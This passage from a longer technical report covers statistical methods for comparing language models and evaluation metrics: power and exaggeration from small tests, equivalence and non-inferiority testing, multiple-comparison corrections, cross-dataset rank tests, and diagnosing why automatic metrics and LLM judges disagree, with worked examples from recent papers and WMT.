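### Why small tests exaggerate

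Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose A is truly two points better than B, and a test has 500 items, of which 50 are discordant. The discordant items would split 30 to 20 on average. But the exact McNemar test requires a split of at least 33 to 17 for significance, a gap of 3.2 points. Every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates the true gap by at least 60%.

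Only about 24% of test sets would produce such a split. Card and colleagues simulated almost the same case and found a power of about 25%. Among significant results, the average gap was 1.9 times the true one, an exaggeration statisticians call a Type M (magnitude) error. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the average significant gap fell to 1.1 times the true one.

When the true gap is smaller, a significant result can also favour the wrong system, which is called a Type S (sign) error. If A is only half a point better in the same 500-item test, A would have a significant lead in 3.7% of test sets and B in 0.6%. About one in seven significant results would then favour B, the weaker system, and any significant gap would be more than six times the true gap.

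Publishing only significant gains makes this worse, because results from test sets on which A happened to do badly are left out. A surprisingly large lead on a small benchmark is therefore likely to shrink on new items.

### Reading a non-significant result

A confidence interval helps show whether a non-significant result comes from nearly equal systems or from a test that was too small. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on how well a language model's stored memories carry over to other models, compares two versions of a method on 172 items. The difference was 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger, and detecting one of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. The data therefore cannot distinguish a small effect from none, as the paper concludes.

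More data can overturn an apparent null result. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much a prompt's wording affects judges, which are language models that grade answers. An earlier version tested three judges from one company and reported no effect on judgements of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, the pooled effect was −0.057, and only four of the individual estimates were within ±0.02, the range the paper treats as negligible.

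A useful power calculation uses a gap that would matter to the reader, chosen independently of the result. Calculating power from the observed gap does not help, because this "post-hoc power" is only the p-value in another form, as Card and colleagues point out. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a post-hoc power of about 50%, however many items the test contained.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

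To show that two systems are nearly equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. The usual procedure tests each direction separately at the 0.05 level, which amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap is inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one tail.

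Suppose A and B have the same score on 500 items, with 50 discordant items split evenly between them. The standard error is √50 / 500, or 1.41 points, so the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 1.41, or 2.3 points, on either side of zero. This shows equivalence with a three-point margin but not with a two-point margin. With the two-point margin, the test finds neither a difference nor equivalence, even though the scores are identical.

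Equivalence tests also need many items. If 10% of items are discordant, two truly equal systems would pass a test with a three-point margin on 500 items only about 37% of the time, because their observed scores would usually differ a little. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 950 items, or about 2,140 with a two-point margin.

A non-inferiority test checks only that one system is not worse than another by more than the margin. It suits a cheaper model or a routine update, where an unexpected improvement would be welcome. Suppose B, the cheaper system, wins 28 of the 50 discordant items and A wins 22. B leads by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 3.5. B is not significantly better than A, and the two are not equivalent with a three-point margin, but B is non-inferior even with a two-point margin.

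Srinivasan and Menzies checked for equivalence as well as differences. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 36.9% of pairs were not significantly different, but only 4.8% had a 90% interval for the difference within ten points of zero, so most of the non-significant results were inconclusive. On SciCode, where all the scores were close together, 75.7% of pairs met the ten-point standard. The equivalence figures may be too high because they come from bootstrap intervals, which are often too narrow on small test sets.

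### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on what the user will do with the result, so a benchmark cannot determine it. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, recommends that before the analysis, evaluators set a threshold at the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one system, given the cost of evaluation and the risks of using the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that it is wasteful to design a test to detect a gain too small to justify paying for the more expensive option.

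The margin can sometimes be calculated from costs. In Srinivasan and Menzies' data, the highest-scoring agent cost $170.78 to run on 48 software tasks, while a cheaper one cost $34.16, a difference of about $2.85 per task. If each failed task costs a company $50 of an engineer's time (an invented figure), the expensive agent pays for itself only if it solves at least 5.7 more tasks in every 100. It led by 14.6 points, but this lead was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The company should probably test both agents on more tasks before paying five times as much.

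The same gap can also matter more at one level of performance than at another. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in 50, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of the failures.

A developer who wants to call a cheaper model "as good" has an incentive to choose a wide margin, so readers should check who chose it and when. *JudgeSense* states that its threshold of ±0.02 was set after the first judge's results.

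A significant gap is too small to matter if its whole confidence interval is below the margin, but often the interval includes the margin. In this report's first example of a paired comparison, A led by three points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3. If a user needs an improvement of at least two points, the data show that A is better but not that it is better by two points or more.

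## Correcting for many models, benchmarks and metrics

Readers of a leaderboard can compare any two of its models, and ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would produce 45 × 0.05, or 2.25, false positives on average. If the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

When ten models on a leaderboard are compared in pairs, each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the tests are not independent. If the models are equally good and the test set is large, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%, compared with 5% for a single test.

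Riezler and Maxwell warned translation researchers about this problem in 2005. By the formula above, comparing all 105 pairs of 15 systems on a benchmark gives a 99.5% chance of at least one false positive. Riezler and Maxwell made five comparisons of nearly equivalent systems and lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.015, which reduces the chance of at least one false positive across the five from about 23% to about 7%. None of their p-values from randomisation tests met the stricter level.

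### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections keep it at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the significant results.

All three compare p-values with stricter thresholds. With *m* tests and a level of *α*, Bonferroni uses *α*/*m* for every test. The other two sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each rank *k* its own threshold:

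Holm: *α* / (*m* − *k* + 1)

Benjamini–Hochberg: *k* × *α* / *m*

Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg starts with the largest and stops at the first one that meets its threshold, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. The table shows both procedures applied to four tests at a level of 0.05.

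| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant results** | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Holm stops at 0.020, so it doesn't accept 0.040, even though 0.040 is below the last threshold. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), Holm accepts every result that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, and it is valid however the tests are related. There is therefore little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value, so it would accept all four results here. The guarantees of Hochberg and Benjamini–Hochberg both require the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular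 way.

The right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. A company that announces a winner from a set of comparisons should use Holm, because one false claim could be embarrassing. A team that screens 1,000 prompt changes and will retest the promising ones can tolerate a few mistakes, so Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable.

Corrections reduce power. If 20% of items are discordant, detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 620 items for a single comparison and about 1,330 with a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs.

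### Which tests belong in one family

A family is the set of tests that a correction counts together. It should include every comparison that could have supported the claim, even if nobody reported it.

In the comparison of nine models on MMLU described earlier, Chandrahas treated all 36 pairs as one family and applied Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, were not significant. All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The values are identical because Holm's procedure stops at the smallest of the three original p-values and treats the other two as not significant as well.

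Correcting for only the eight neighbouring gaps would have given the same result, since the other 28 comparisons were all clearly significant and Holm's procedure had already moved past them. The correction still mattered, because ordinary unpaired z tests give the three gaps p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, which would be significant with no correction or with Benjamini–Hochberg.

Because the comparison was unpaired, Chandrahas describes three as an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps. If pairing reduced the standard errors by 30%, the typical reduction Wang found, the p-values would fall to about 0.002 or lower and all three gaps would be significant after Holm's correction. The re-analysis is therefore weak evidence that these models were tied.

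Corrections also require more shuffles. With 105 pairs, Holm's first threshold is 0.00048, but the smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can give is about 0.001. No result can pass with fewer than 2,099 shuffles.

Defining the family of tests is harder when there are several metrics. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 language models to write programs in seven programming languages. It measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of each correct program on two problem sets, one with 99 LeetCode exercises and one with ten heavier computations. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and the paper applies Holm's correction to these pairs separately for each metric on each problem set.

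This gives six families. Each has at most a 5% chance of containing a false positive, but the chance of one somewhere in the six could be as high as 30%. Separate families suit a reader who cares only about speed. They are less suitable for the paper's combined ranking, in which one model "dominates" another if it is significantly better on at least one metric and significantly worse on none. A false positive on any of the three metrics could put one model above another, so a family of all 234 tests on a problem set would fit that claim better. (A claim that a model is better on every metric does not need this correction, because one false positive would not be enough to support it.)

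*PerfArena* also tests whether models that solve more problems write more efficient programs. The four p-values, for running time and energy on the two problem sets, are 0.005, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.18. Three are below 0.05, but only the first remains significant after Holm's correction.

No correction can fix p-values that were too small to begin with. Rua and colleagues applied Holm's correction to two bootstrap analyses of running time on the LeetCode set. They found significant differences in 42 of the 78 pairs when the bootstrap resampled whole problems, and in 53 when it treated the seven language versions of each problem as unrelated.

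A model can also survive a corrected comparison without being good. GPT-5.4 mini solved only 24 of the 70 tasks in the heavier set and had an estimated 31% chance of beating another model on speed. It still counts as a "tied leader" because no other model was significantly faster on the few tasks that both had solved.

### One shuffle for all the metrics

Metrics computed on the same outputs are usually correlated. In *PerfArena*, running time and energy use rank the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 on the two problem sets. Bonferroni and Holm ignore this, so they are stricter than necessary. The Westfall–Young method uses the correlation by extending the approximate randomisation test to several metrics:

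1. For each item, decide at random whether to swap the two systems' outputs, and apply the same decision to every metric.
2. Recompute the gap on each metric and divide it by the standard deviation of that metric's shuffled gaps.
3. Record the largest of these standardised gaps, ignoring their signs.
4. Repeat *R* times. For each metric, count the shuffles whose largest standardised gap is at least as large as the metric's real one. If there are *c* of them, the adjusted p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

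Dividing by the standard deviation puts the metrics on a common scale. Otherwise, a metric with large numbers would always supply the largest gap.

Suppose an analyst marks the same answers by exact match and by a more lenient rule. Under each rule there are 15 discordant items, of which system A wins 12 and B wins 3, so each p-value is 0.035. Bonferroni doubles this to 0.070, and neither result is significant under Holm's method either. But 14 of the discordant items are the same under both rules, with the same winner, and each rule has only one of its own. Swapping the two systems' marks on these 16 items in every possible way gives 65,536 patterns, and in 3,032 of them at least one rule shows a gap as large as the real one. The adjusted p-value is therefore 0.046, and both results are significant. If the rules had no discordant items in common, it would be 0.069, close to Bonferroni's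 0.070. If they had all 15 in common, it would be 0.035, the same as the unadjusted p-value.

Larger studies show the same advantage. In one dataset from *Multiple testing* (2026), a version of this method found 74 significant results, while Holm found 53. In simulations from *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), the method had 20% to 250% more power than Holm. The gains were largest with many highly correlated tests, so the benefit should be smaller in an evaluation with three or four metrics.

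Analysts can also take the largest standardised gap across tasks instead of metrics. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this approach to test whether a change has made a language model worse. Different tasks have different items, so the test has less correlation between gaps to exploit, but it can still detect a sharp drop on one task that an overall average would hide.

### Comparing systems across several datasets

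When researchers want to know whether one system tends to beat another across datasets, including ones they have not tried, each dataset counts as one observation. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon test for two systems and the Friedman test for more. Demšar reviewed papers from a leading machine learning conference between 1999 and 2003 and found that many drew conclusions from a table of separate tests on every pair of systems.

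The Friedman test ranks the systems on each dataset, so it doesn't matter if scores on one dataset are generally higher than on another. With *k* systems, *N* datasets and average ranks *R̄ⱼ*, the statistic is

χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × ( Σ*R̄ⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)² / 4 )

A large value means the average ranks differ more than chance would explain, but it does not show which systems differ. In the usual follow-up, the Nemenyi test, two systems are considered different if their average ranks are far enough apart.

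Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that using mean ranks makes the comparison between systems A and B depend on which other systems are in the study. Their example has five systems and 20 datasets, with higher ranks for better scores.

| System | Score on datasets 1–10 | Score on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
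| A | 50 | 80 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 4.5 |

A and B each win ten datasets by the same margin, so a direct comparison gives p = 1. With all five systems, χ² is 48, which is highly significant, and the follow-up test requires a difference of about 1.4 in average rank. A and B differ by 1.5, so B counts as significantly better. They differ because C, D and E all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets but not on the last ten.

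The same thing could happen by accident if a researcher includes several weaker variants of a new method. Whenever the new method beats an older method, its variants may do so too, pushing the older method further down the ranking. Extra systems can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a direct sign test had 94% power to separate two systems, but the rank-based test had less than 5% once the study included three much better systems.

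They recommend comparing each pair of systems with a sign test or Wilcoxon test, then correcting for the number of pairs. This seems right, because other systems then affect a pair's result only through the correction. The sign test makes fewer assumptions but cannot reach significance with fewer than six datasets.

Other studies report the number of datasets on which a new system is significantly better. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show that simply counting p-values below 0.05 can exaggerate this number. With 100 independent datasets and two equal systems, the count would be five on average. They recommend Holm's procedure for identifying the datasets with a real improvement. In one example, a method for classifying product reviews had p-values below 0.05 in 10 of 12 tests, but only six survived Holm's correction. (Benjamini–Hochberg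 would keep all ten.)

If the datasets are independent, a count based on Fisher's method can find more. To test whether A is better on at least *u* of *N* datasets, it sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest:

−2 × Σ ln *p*

If A were no better on the remaining datasets, this sum would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2(*N* − *u* + 1) degrees of freedom. Dror and colleagues applied the method to two programs for analysing sentence structure. One scored higher on all seven types of text, but only two p-values were below 0.05, and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Holm's method would support a claim about one type of text. Fisher's method supports the claim that the program is better on at least five, because so many fairly small p-values would be unlikely by chance, but it doesn't identify which five.

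### Choosing metrics and checkpoints after seeing the results

A correction works only if the analyst counts every comparison. Suppose a developer computes 20 unrelated metrics for a new model that is no better than the old one. There is a 40% chance that at least one metric will significantly favour the new model. If the developer publishes only that metric, readers will see a single convincing result and won't know that a correction is necessary.

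Checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training, create the same problem. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and any two of them disagree on 50 of 500 items. The standard error of the difference between two is then 1.4 points, and the highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the average of the ten. That lead would disappear on new items. Developers should therefore choose a checkpoint on one set of items and report its score on another. (Companies that test many private versions and submit only the best to a leaderboard benefit from the same kind of luck.)

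When there are too few items to split into two sets, analysts can correct for the choice of setting instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* points out that p-values for different settings are usually highly correlated when computed from the same data, so the Westfall–Young method is a good option here too, provided the data allow a valid shuffle.

The best remedy is pre-specification, in which the team writes down the main metric, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the datasets, the significance test and the family of comparisons before seeing any test results. A public, dated plan lets readers check that the team followed it. The team can still explore other metrics, but should label those results as exploratory and test any surprising ones on new items.

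Pre-specification can also recover some of the power lost to corrections. A team that specifies a single main metric does not need to correct for the others. If several metrics matter, the team can fix their order in advance and test each at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first non-significant result. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, because a false positive can occur only if the first metric with no real difference comes out significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example with four p-values, only one result was significant under Holm, but all four would have been significant under a fixed order. However, if the first metric shows no significant difference, the team cannot claim a difference on any of the others, however small their p-values.

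## Finding out why metrics disagree

When two metrics rank the same systems differently, an analyst can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Test whether each gap is larger than chance would explain.
2. Test whether the metrics really point in opposite directions.
3. Look for a fault in the scoring.
4. Ask whether the metrics measure different things, and which one tracks the goal.

This order saves work because debating what a metric measures is pointless if chance could have produced the conflict or a program is parsing some of the answers incorrectly.

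### Testing each gap

In a simple case, Riezler and Maxwell tested a translation system with an added reranker. The standard system produced up to 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence, and the reranker used extra features to choose among them.

| Metric | Standard system | With reranker | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 6.43 | 6.58 | +0.15 | below 0.0001 |
| BLEU | 30.1% | 29.8% | −0.3 points | 0.158 |
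| F-score | 38.5% | 38.3% | −0.2 points | 0.424 |

The NIST gain would remain significant after a correction for testing three metrics. The other two p-values imply rough 95% intervals of −0.7 to +0.1 points for the change in BLEU and −0.7 to +0.3 for the change in F-score, so the reranker may not have lowered either score.

Miller's two fictional models are a harder case. Dreadnought beats Galleon on two benchmarks out of three, but the only significant lead is Galleon's.

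| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 | below 0.001 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to 1.0 | 0.14 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to 0.7 | 0.11 |

Someone who counted wins would choose Dreadnought. Miller argues that a careful analyst would tend towards the opposite conclusion, because the differences on HumanEval and MGSM are indistinguishable from noise. Each is, taken separately, but both intervals still include a lead of six points or more for Dreadnought. Both differences also favor Dreadnought, so they are worth testing together.

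### Testing whether the metrics conflict

A significant result on one metric and a non-significant result on another do not show that the metrics conflict. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) makes this point about research in general. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) gives an example of two independent experiments with equal precision and p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The difference between their results is not statistically significant, even though the first p-value seems to show strong evidence and the second none. The results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4.

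Two metrics can also differ in how strongly they favour a system without favouring different systems. Statisticians call a difference in size a quantitative interaction and a difference in direction a qualitative one. Riezler and Maxwell's results show a quantitative interaction. The reranker's NIST score is at least 3.9 standard errors above the standard system's and its BLEU score is 1.4 below, so the two differences are at least 5.3 standard errors apart. Chance would not explain a gap that large, however the two metrics are correlated. Something in the reranker's output raised its NIST score but not its BLEU score, but the data do not establish that the standard system would score higher on BLEU with a larger test set.

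The clearest evidence of a qualitative conflict is a pair of significant gaps in opposite directions. An analyst who requires a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or lower for each gap will report a conflict where none exists at most 5% of the time, even when both metrics are computed from the same outputs. Yeh's results for recall and precision meet this standard. Searching many pairs of metrics for a conflict still requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

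With several separate benchmarks, a test that Gail and Simon published in 1985 can combine weaker evidence. They designed it for medical trials in which a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others. For each benchmark, the analyst divides the gap by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for each system:

*Q*_A = Σ (gap / SE)² over the benchmarks where A leads

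*Q*_B = Σ (gap / SE)² over the benchmarks where B leads

The test statistic *Q* is the smaller of the two sums. It is large only if there is substantial evidence on both sides. With *K* benchmarks,

*p* = Σ Pr( Binomial(*K* − 1, ½) = *h* ) × Pr( χ²_*h* > *Q* ), for *h* from 1 to *K* − 1

where χ²_*h* has a chi-squared distribution with *h* degrees of freedom. At the 0.05 level, *Q* must be above about 2.71 for two benchmarks and 4.23 for three. The R function by Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, computes the p-value from the gaps and their standard errors, so nobody needs the item-by-item results.

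In Miller's example, Galleon's sum is (2.5/0.7)², or 12.8, and Dreadnought's is (3.1/2.1)² + (2.7/1.7)², or 4.7. *Q* is the smaller sum, 4.7, so p is ½ × 0.030 + ¼ × 0.095, or about 0.04. This is moderate evidence that each model is better on at least one benchmark. Dreadnought's two leads are each about 1.5 standard errors. One lead of that size would be unremarkable, but two are less likely to occur by chance. The conflict is therefore worth explaining, even though two of the three gaps are not significant individually.

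The test assumes that the gaps are independent. This is reasonable for Miller's benchmarks, which have different questions, but not for NIST, BLEU and an F-score computed on the same 2,000 sentences. When all the scores come from the same items, the rule of two significant gaps is safer.

### Looking for a scoring fault

A scoring fault can make a false conflict look statistically convincing. The best place to look for one is in the items where one metric favours A and the other favours B. Reading 50 of the outputs for these items will often reveal a common fault.

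Answer extraction is easy to check. Suppose a program looks for a single letter, but system A sometimes writes its answer in words. If the program rejects 20 correct answers out of 500, A's accuracy drops by four percentage points, while a judge who reads the whole answer would accept all 20.

Other choices are less clearly mistakes. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian language models that differed only in their training data, and scored them on the same tasks in two ways.

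| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The question without the options | The question with lettered options |
| Metric | Share of questions right | Probability of the correct answer |
| Adjustment for answer length | None | Log-probability per character |
| Rescaling of task scores | Chance becomes zero | Standard deviations from the average |
| Averaging | Over categories of task | Over tasks |

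The two setups ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. The model that came first under setup A came last under setup B. Because the setups differ in several ways, this comparison does not show which difference caused the reversal. An analyst who finds a similar conflict should change one setting at a time and see when the order flips.

A few invented numbers show how such choices can reverse a ranking:

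- **Metric.** Model X gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on every question and each of two wrong answers 30%. It gets every question right, with an average probability of 40%. Model Y gives the correct answer 90% on half the questions and 20% on the rest, where it prefers a wrong answer. It gets only half the questions right, but its average probability is 55%.
- **Length.** Each extra word lowers the total probability of an answer, so unadjusted scores favour short ones. If a correct answer of 20 characters has a log-probability of −10 and a wrong one of five characters has −6, the wrong answer wins. Per character, the correct answer wins by −0.5 to −1.2.
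- **Averaging.** On eight reading tasks and two translation tasks, A scores 70% on reading and 40% on translation, while B scores 65% and 55%. A leads by 64% to 63% if every task counts equally. B leads by 60% to 55% if the two categories do.

Length can affect judges too. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations against a rubric, or list of criteria. According to the reference labels, 20 answers were too short and 14 were too long. The judge recognised 14 of the overly short answers but only two of the overly long ones. Such a judge would hardly penalise a system for long-winded answers, so it could easily conflict with a metric that rewards brevity.

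### When two judges give different p-values

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared research agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which search the literature and write long answers. The agents answered 65 questions about AI research, and two judges checked the answers against 931 criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used a paired randomisation test to compare Google's agent with OpenAI's.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Google's lead, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
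|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 62.0% | 7.3 | 2.7 to 11.7 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 77.1% | 3.9 | −2.5 to 9.7 | 0.219 |

The paper describes the ranking of these two agents as "judge-dependent". This overstates the evidence, since both judges rank Google's agent first. Its lead differs by 3.4 points between the judges. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.9 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.38.

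Because both judges marked the same answers, a better approach would be to subtract Google's lead under one judge from its lead under the other for each question, then test whether the average of these 65 differences is zero. A randomisation test could do this by swapping the two judges' leads on randomly chosen questions. Going by the published intervals, the result would be significant only if the judges' leads correlated above about 0.83 across questions. That seems unlikely, because their scores for the two agents correlated at only 0.54 and 0.71.

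The evidence of disagreement about xAI's agent is stronger. Gemini 3 Flash gave all three agents higher scores than Claude did, by 15.1 points for OpenAI's, 11.8 for Google's and 3.9 for xAI's. An equal increase for every agent would not affect comparisons between them, but the increase was 11.2 points larger for OpenAI's agent than for xAI's. That difference is about four standard errors, according to a rough estimate from the published intervals and correlations. The judges therefore seem to disagree about how far behind xAI's agent is, although both place it last.

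Sorting the disagreements by type can show where they are most common. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of criteria, but on 27.9% of those that required critical analysis. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash counted a criterion as met and Claude did not. To find out which judge is right, people would need to mark a sample of the disputed answers without seeing either verdict.

### Sensitive metrics and valid metrics

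If the metrics still disagree after these checks, they probably measure different things. BLEU gives more credit than NIST for long matching sequences, and so for word order, while NIST gives more credit for choosing the right words. Riezler and Maxwell's F-score compares grammatical relations. A reranker could plausibly improve word choice and slightly worsen word order.

A metric can detect small differences between systems without measuring translation quality. Counting commas, for example, would give very small p-values for many pairs of systems. Riezler and Maxwell recommend NIST for comparing similar systems because it detected a difference that the other metrics missed, but their experiment included no human ratings, so it cannot show that the reranker's translations were better.

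Qian and colleagues face the same difficulty. They prefer scoring methods under which scores rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For small models, scoring by the probability of the correct answer did better than the other methods in 93% of comparisons on these criteria. For three larger models, it did so in 63%. Qian and colleagues caution that a method could meet all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability.

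To find out which metric tracks the goal, an analyst needs some independent measure of the goal. In translation, researchers usually use human ratings.

### Comparing metrics with human judgement

WMT, the annual machine translation conference, has compared metrics with human ratings since 2007. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) describe how the conference's method changed in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Until 2013, the organisers used rank correlation, which penalises a metric equally for reversing the order of two nearly identical systems and two very different ones. In 2014 they switched to Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of differences but gives too much influence to outliers.

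Suppose raters give five systems scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 30, and a metric gives them 73, 72, 71, 70 and 30. The correlation is 0.99 even though the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order, because the raters and the metric both score the fifth system far below the others.

In 2021, WMT adopted pairwise accuracy, which researchers usually credit to a paper by Kocmi and colleagues from that year. It is the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order. In the example above it is 4 out of 10, worse than tossing a coin. The argument for this measure is that people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. (It contains the same information as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, since τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.)

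A version of MetricX, a language model trained on human ratings, was the best of 21 metrics for English-to-German translation in 2022. It ranked 74 of 91 pairs of systems (81%) in the same order as human raters did. BLEU came last, with 57 pairs (63%). So when these two metrics disagree about similar translation systems, MetricX is the better guide to which one human raters would prefer.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

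Pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie and a clear win alike. Thompson and colleagues therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which uses p-values from paired randomisation tests. For each pair of systems, *p* is one-sided. It is close to 0 if the evidence favours the first system, close to 1 if it favours the second, and about 0.5 if they are level. The score is the average over all pairs of

1 − | *p*_human − *p*_metric |

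| *p* from human ratings | *p* from the metric | Credit, pairwise accuracy | Credit, soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the third row, the raters and the metric both score the systems almost equally, so it hardly matters that they rank them in opposite orders. In the last row, the metric shows a clear difference that the raters barely noticed.

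On the 2022 English-to-German data, pairwise accuracy gave the 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores, including a five-way tie. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own score and raised the number of metric pairs that differed significantly from 108 to 163, out of 210. It was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems or sentences. In 2024, WMT made it the official measure for ranking metrics at the level of whole systems.

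Here too, a stable ranking of the metrics can still be wrong, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true one. Their measure also gives a metric less credit for being more certain than the raters, which is debatable, since the raters may be uncertain only because they rated too few sentences. For simplicity, the significance calculations treat BLEU as an average of sentence scores, although it isn't one.

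### Validating a metric for a new task

A metric that tracks human ratings in one field may not in another. Thompson and colleagues note that metrics trained on human ratings are sensitive to changes in subject matter. Even within WMT 2012, the metrics Graham and colleagues tested agreed with raters much more often on Spanish-to-English than on English-to-Spanish. A team that evaluates legal summaries or customer support should therefore collect some ratings of its own.

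Few teams have enough systems to compute a useful pairwise accuracy. Three systems make only three pairs, while WMT's comparisons used 12 to 15 systems. A team with two systems and two conflicting metrics can use ratings more efficiently by collecting them on the items where the metrics prefer different outputs, because each rating then supports one metric over the other. For example, raters who do not know which system wrote which output might compare 200 such pairs and agree with the first metric on 120 and the second on 80. A sign test then gives p = 0.006, which is good evidence that the first metric agrees with raters more often on these items.

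The raters need to judge the quality that matters to the user. If they judge a legal summary only on its fluency, their ratings will favour a metric that rewards fluency, even if the summary leaves out an important clause.

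## Choosing a model when the metrics still disagree

When two metrics disagree and both measure something the user cares about, more data will not show which system to choose. The user needs a rule for turning several scores into one choice. The table compares some common rules for choosing between systems A and B on three uncorrelated metrics, with two-sided tests at the 0.05 level. In the last column, A is truly better on all three metrics and each test has 80% power.

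| Rule for preferring one system | Chance of preferring either one when they are equal | Chance of preferring A when it is better on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better on one main metric, not much worse on the others | Below 5% | Up to 80% |
| Significantly better on every metric | 0.003% | 51% |
| Significantly better on at least one metric, significantly worse on none | 13.9% | 99% |
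| Significantly higher average of the three metrics | 5% | Over 99% |
| Higher score on every metric, without a test | 25% | 99% |
| Higher score on most metrics, without a test | 100% | Over 99% |

### One main metric, with limits on the others

A user with one goal and a few constraints can choose a main metric and require A to be significantly better on it. On the other metrics, A only has to be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. For example, a company might want a coding assistant that solves more tasks without writing much less readable code. Improvements on the other metrics don't count under this rule, so it is unsuitable if they matter to the user.

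Testing the constraints can take more data than testing the goal. If 10% of items are discordant, showing that two equally good systems are within a two-point margin takes about 1,550 items, five times as many as detecting a five-point gain.

Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If each version is 1.5 points worse than the last on a secondary metric, every update is within a two-point margin, but five updates lower the score by 7.5 points. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline prevents this.

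### Better on every metric

A stricter rule is to choose A only if it is significantly better on every metric. If A is not really better on one of them, it can be chosen only if the test on that metric gives a false positive. The chance of this is at most 5%, or 2.5% with a two-sided test, because only half of a two-sided test's false positives favour A. Each test can therefore use the full 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

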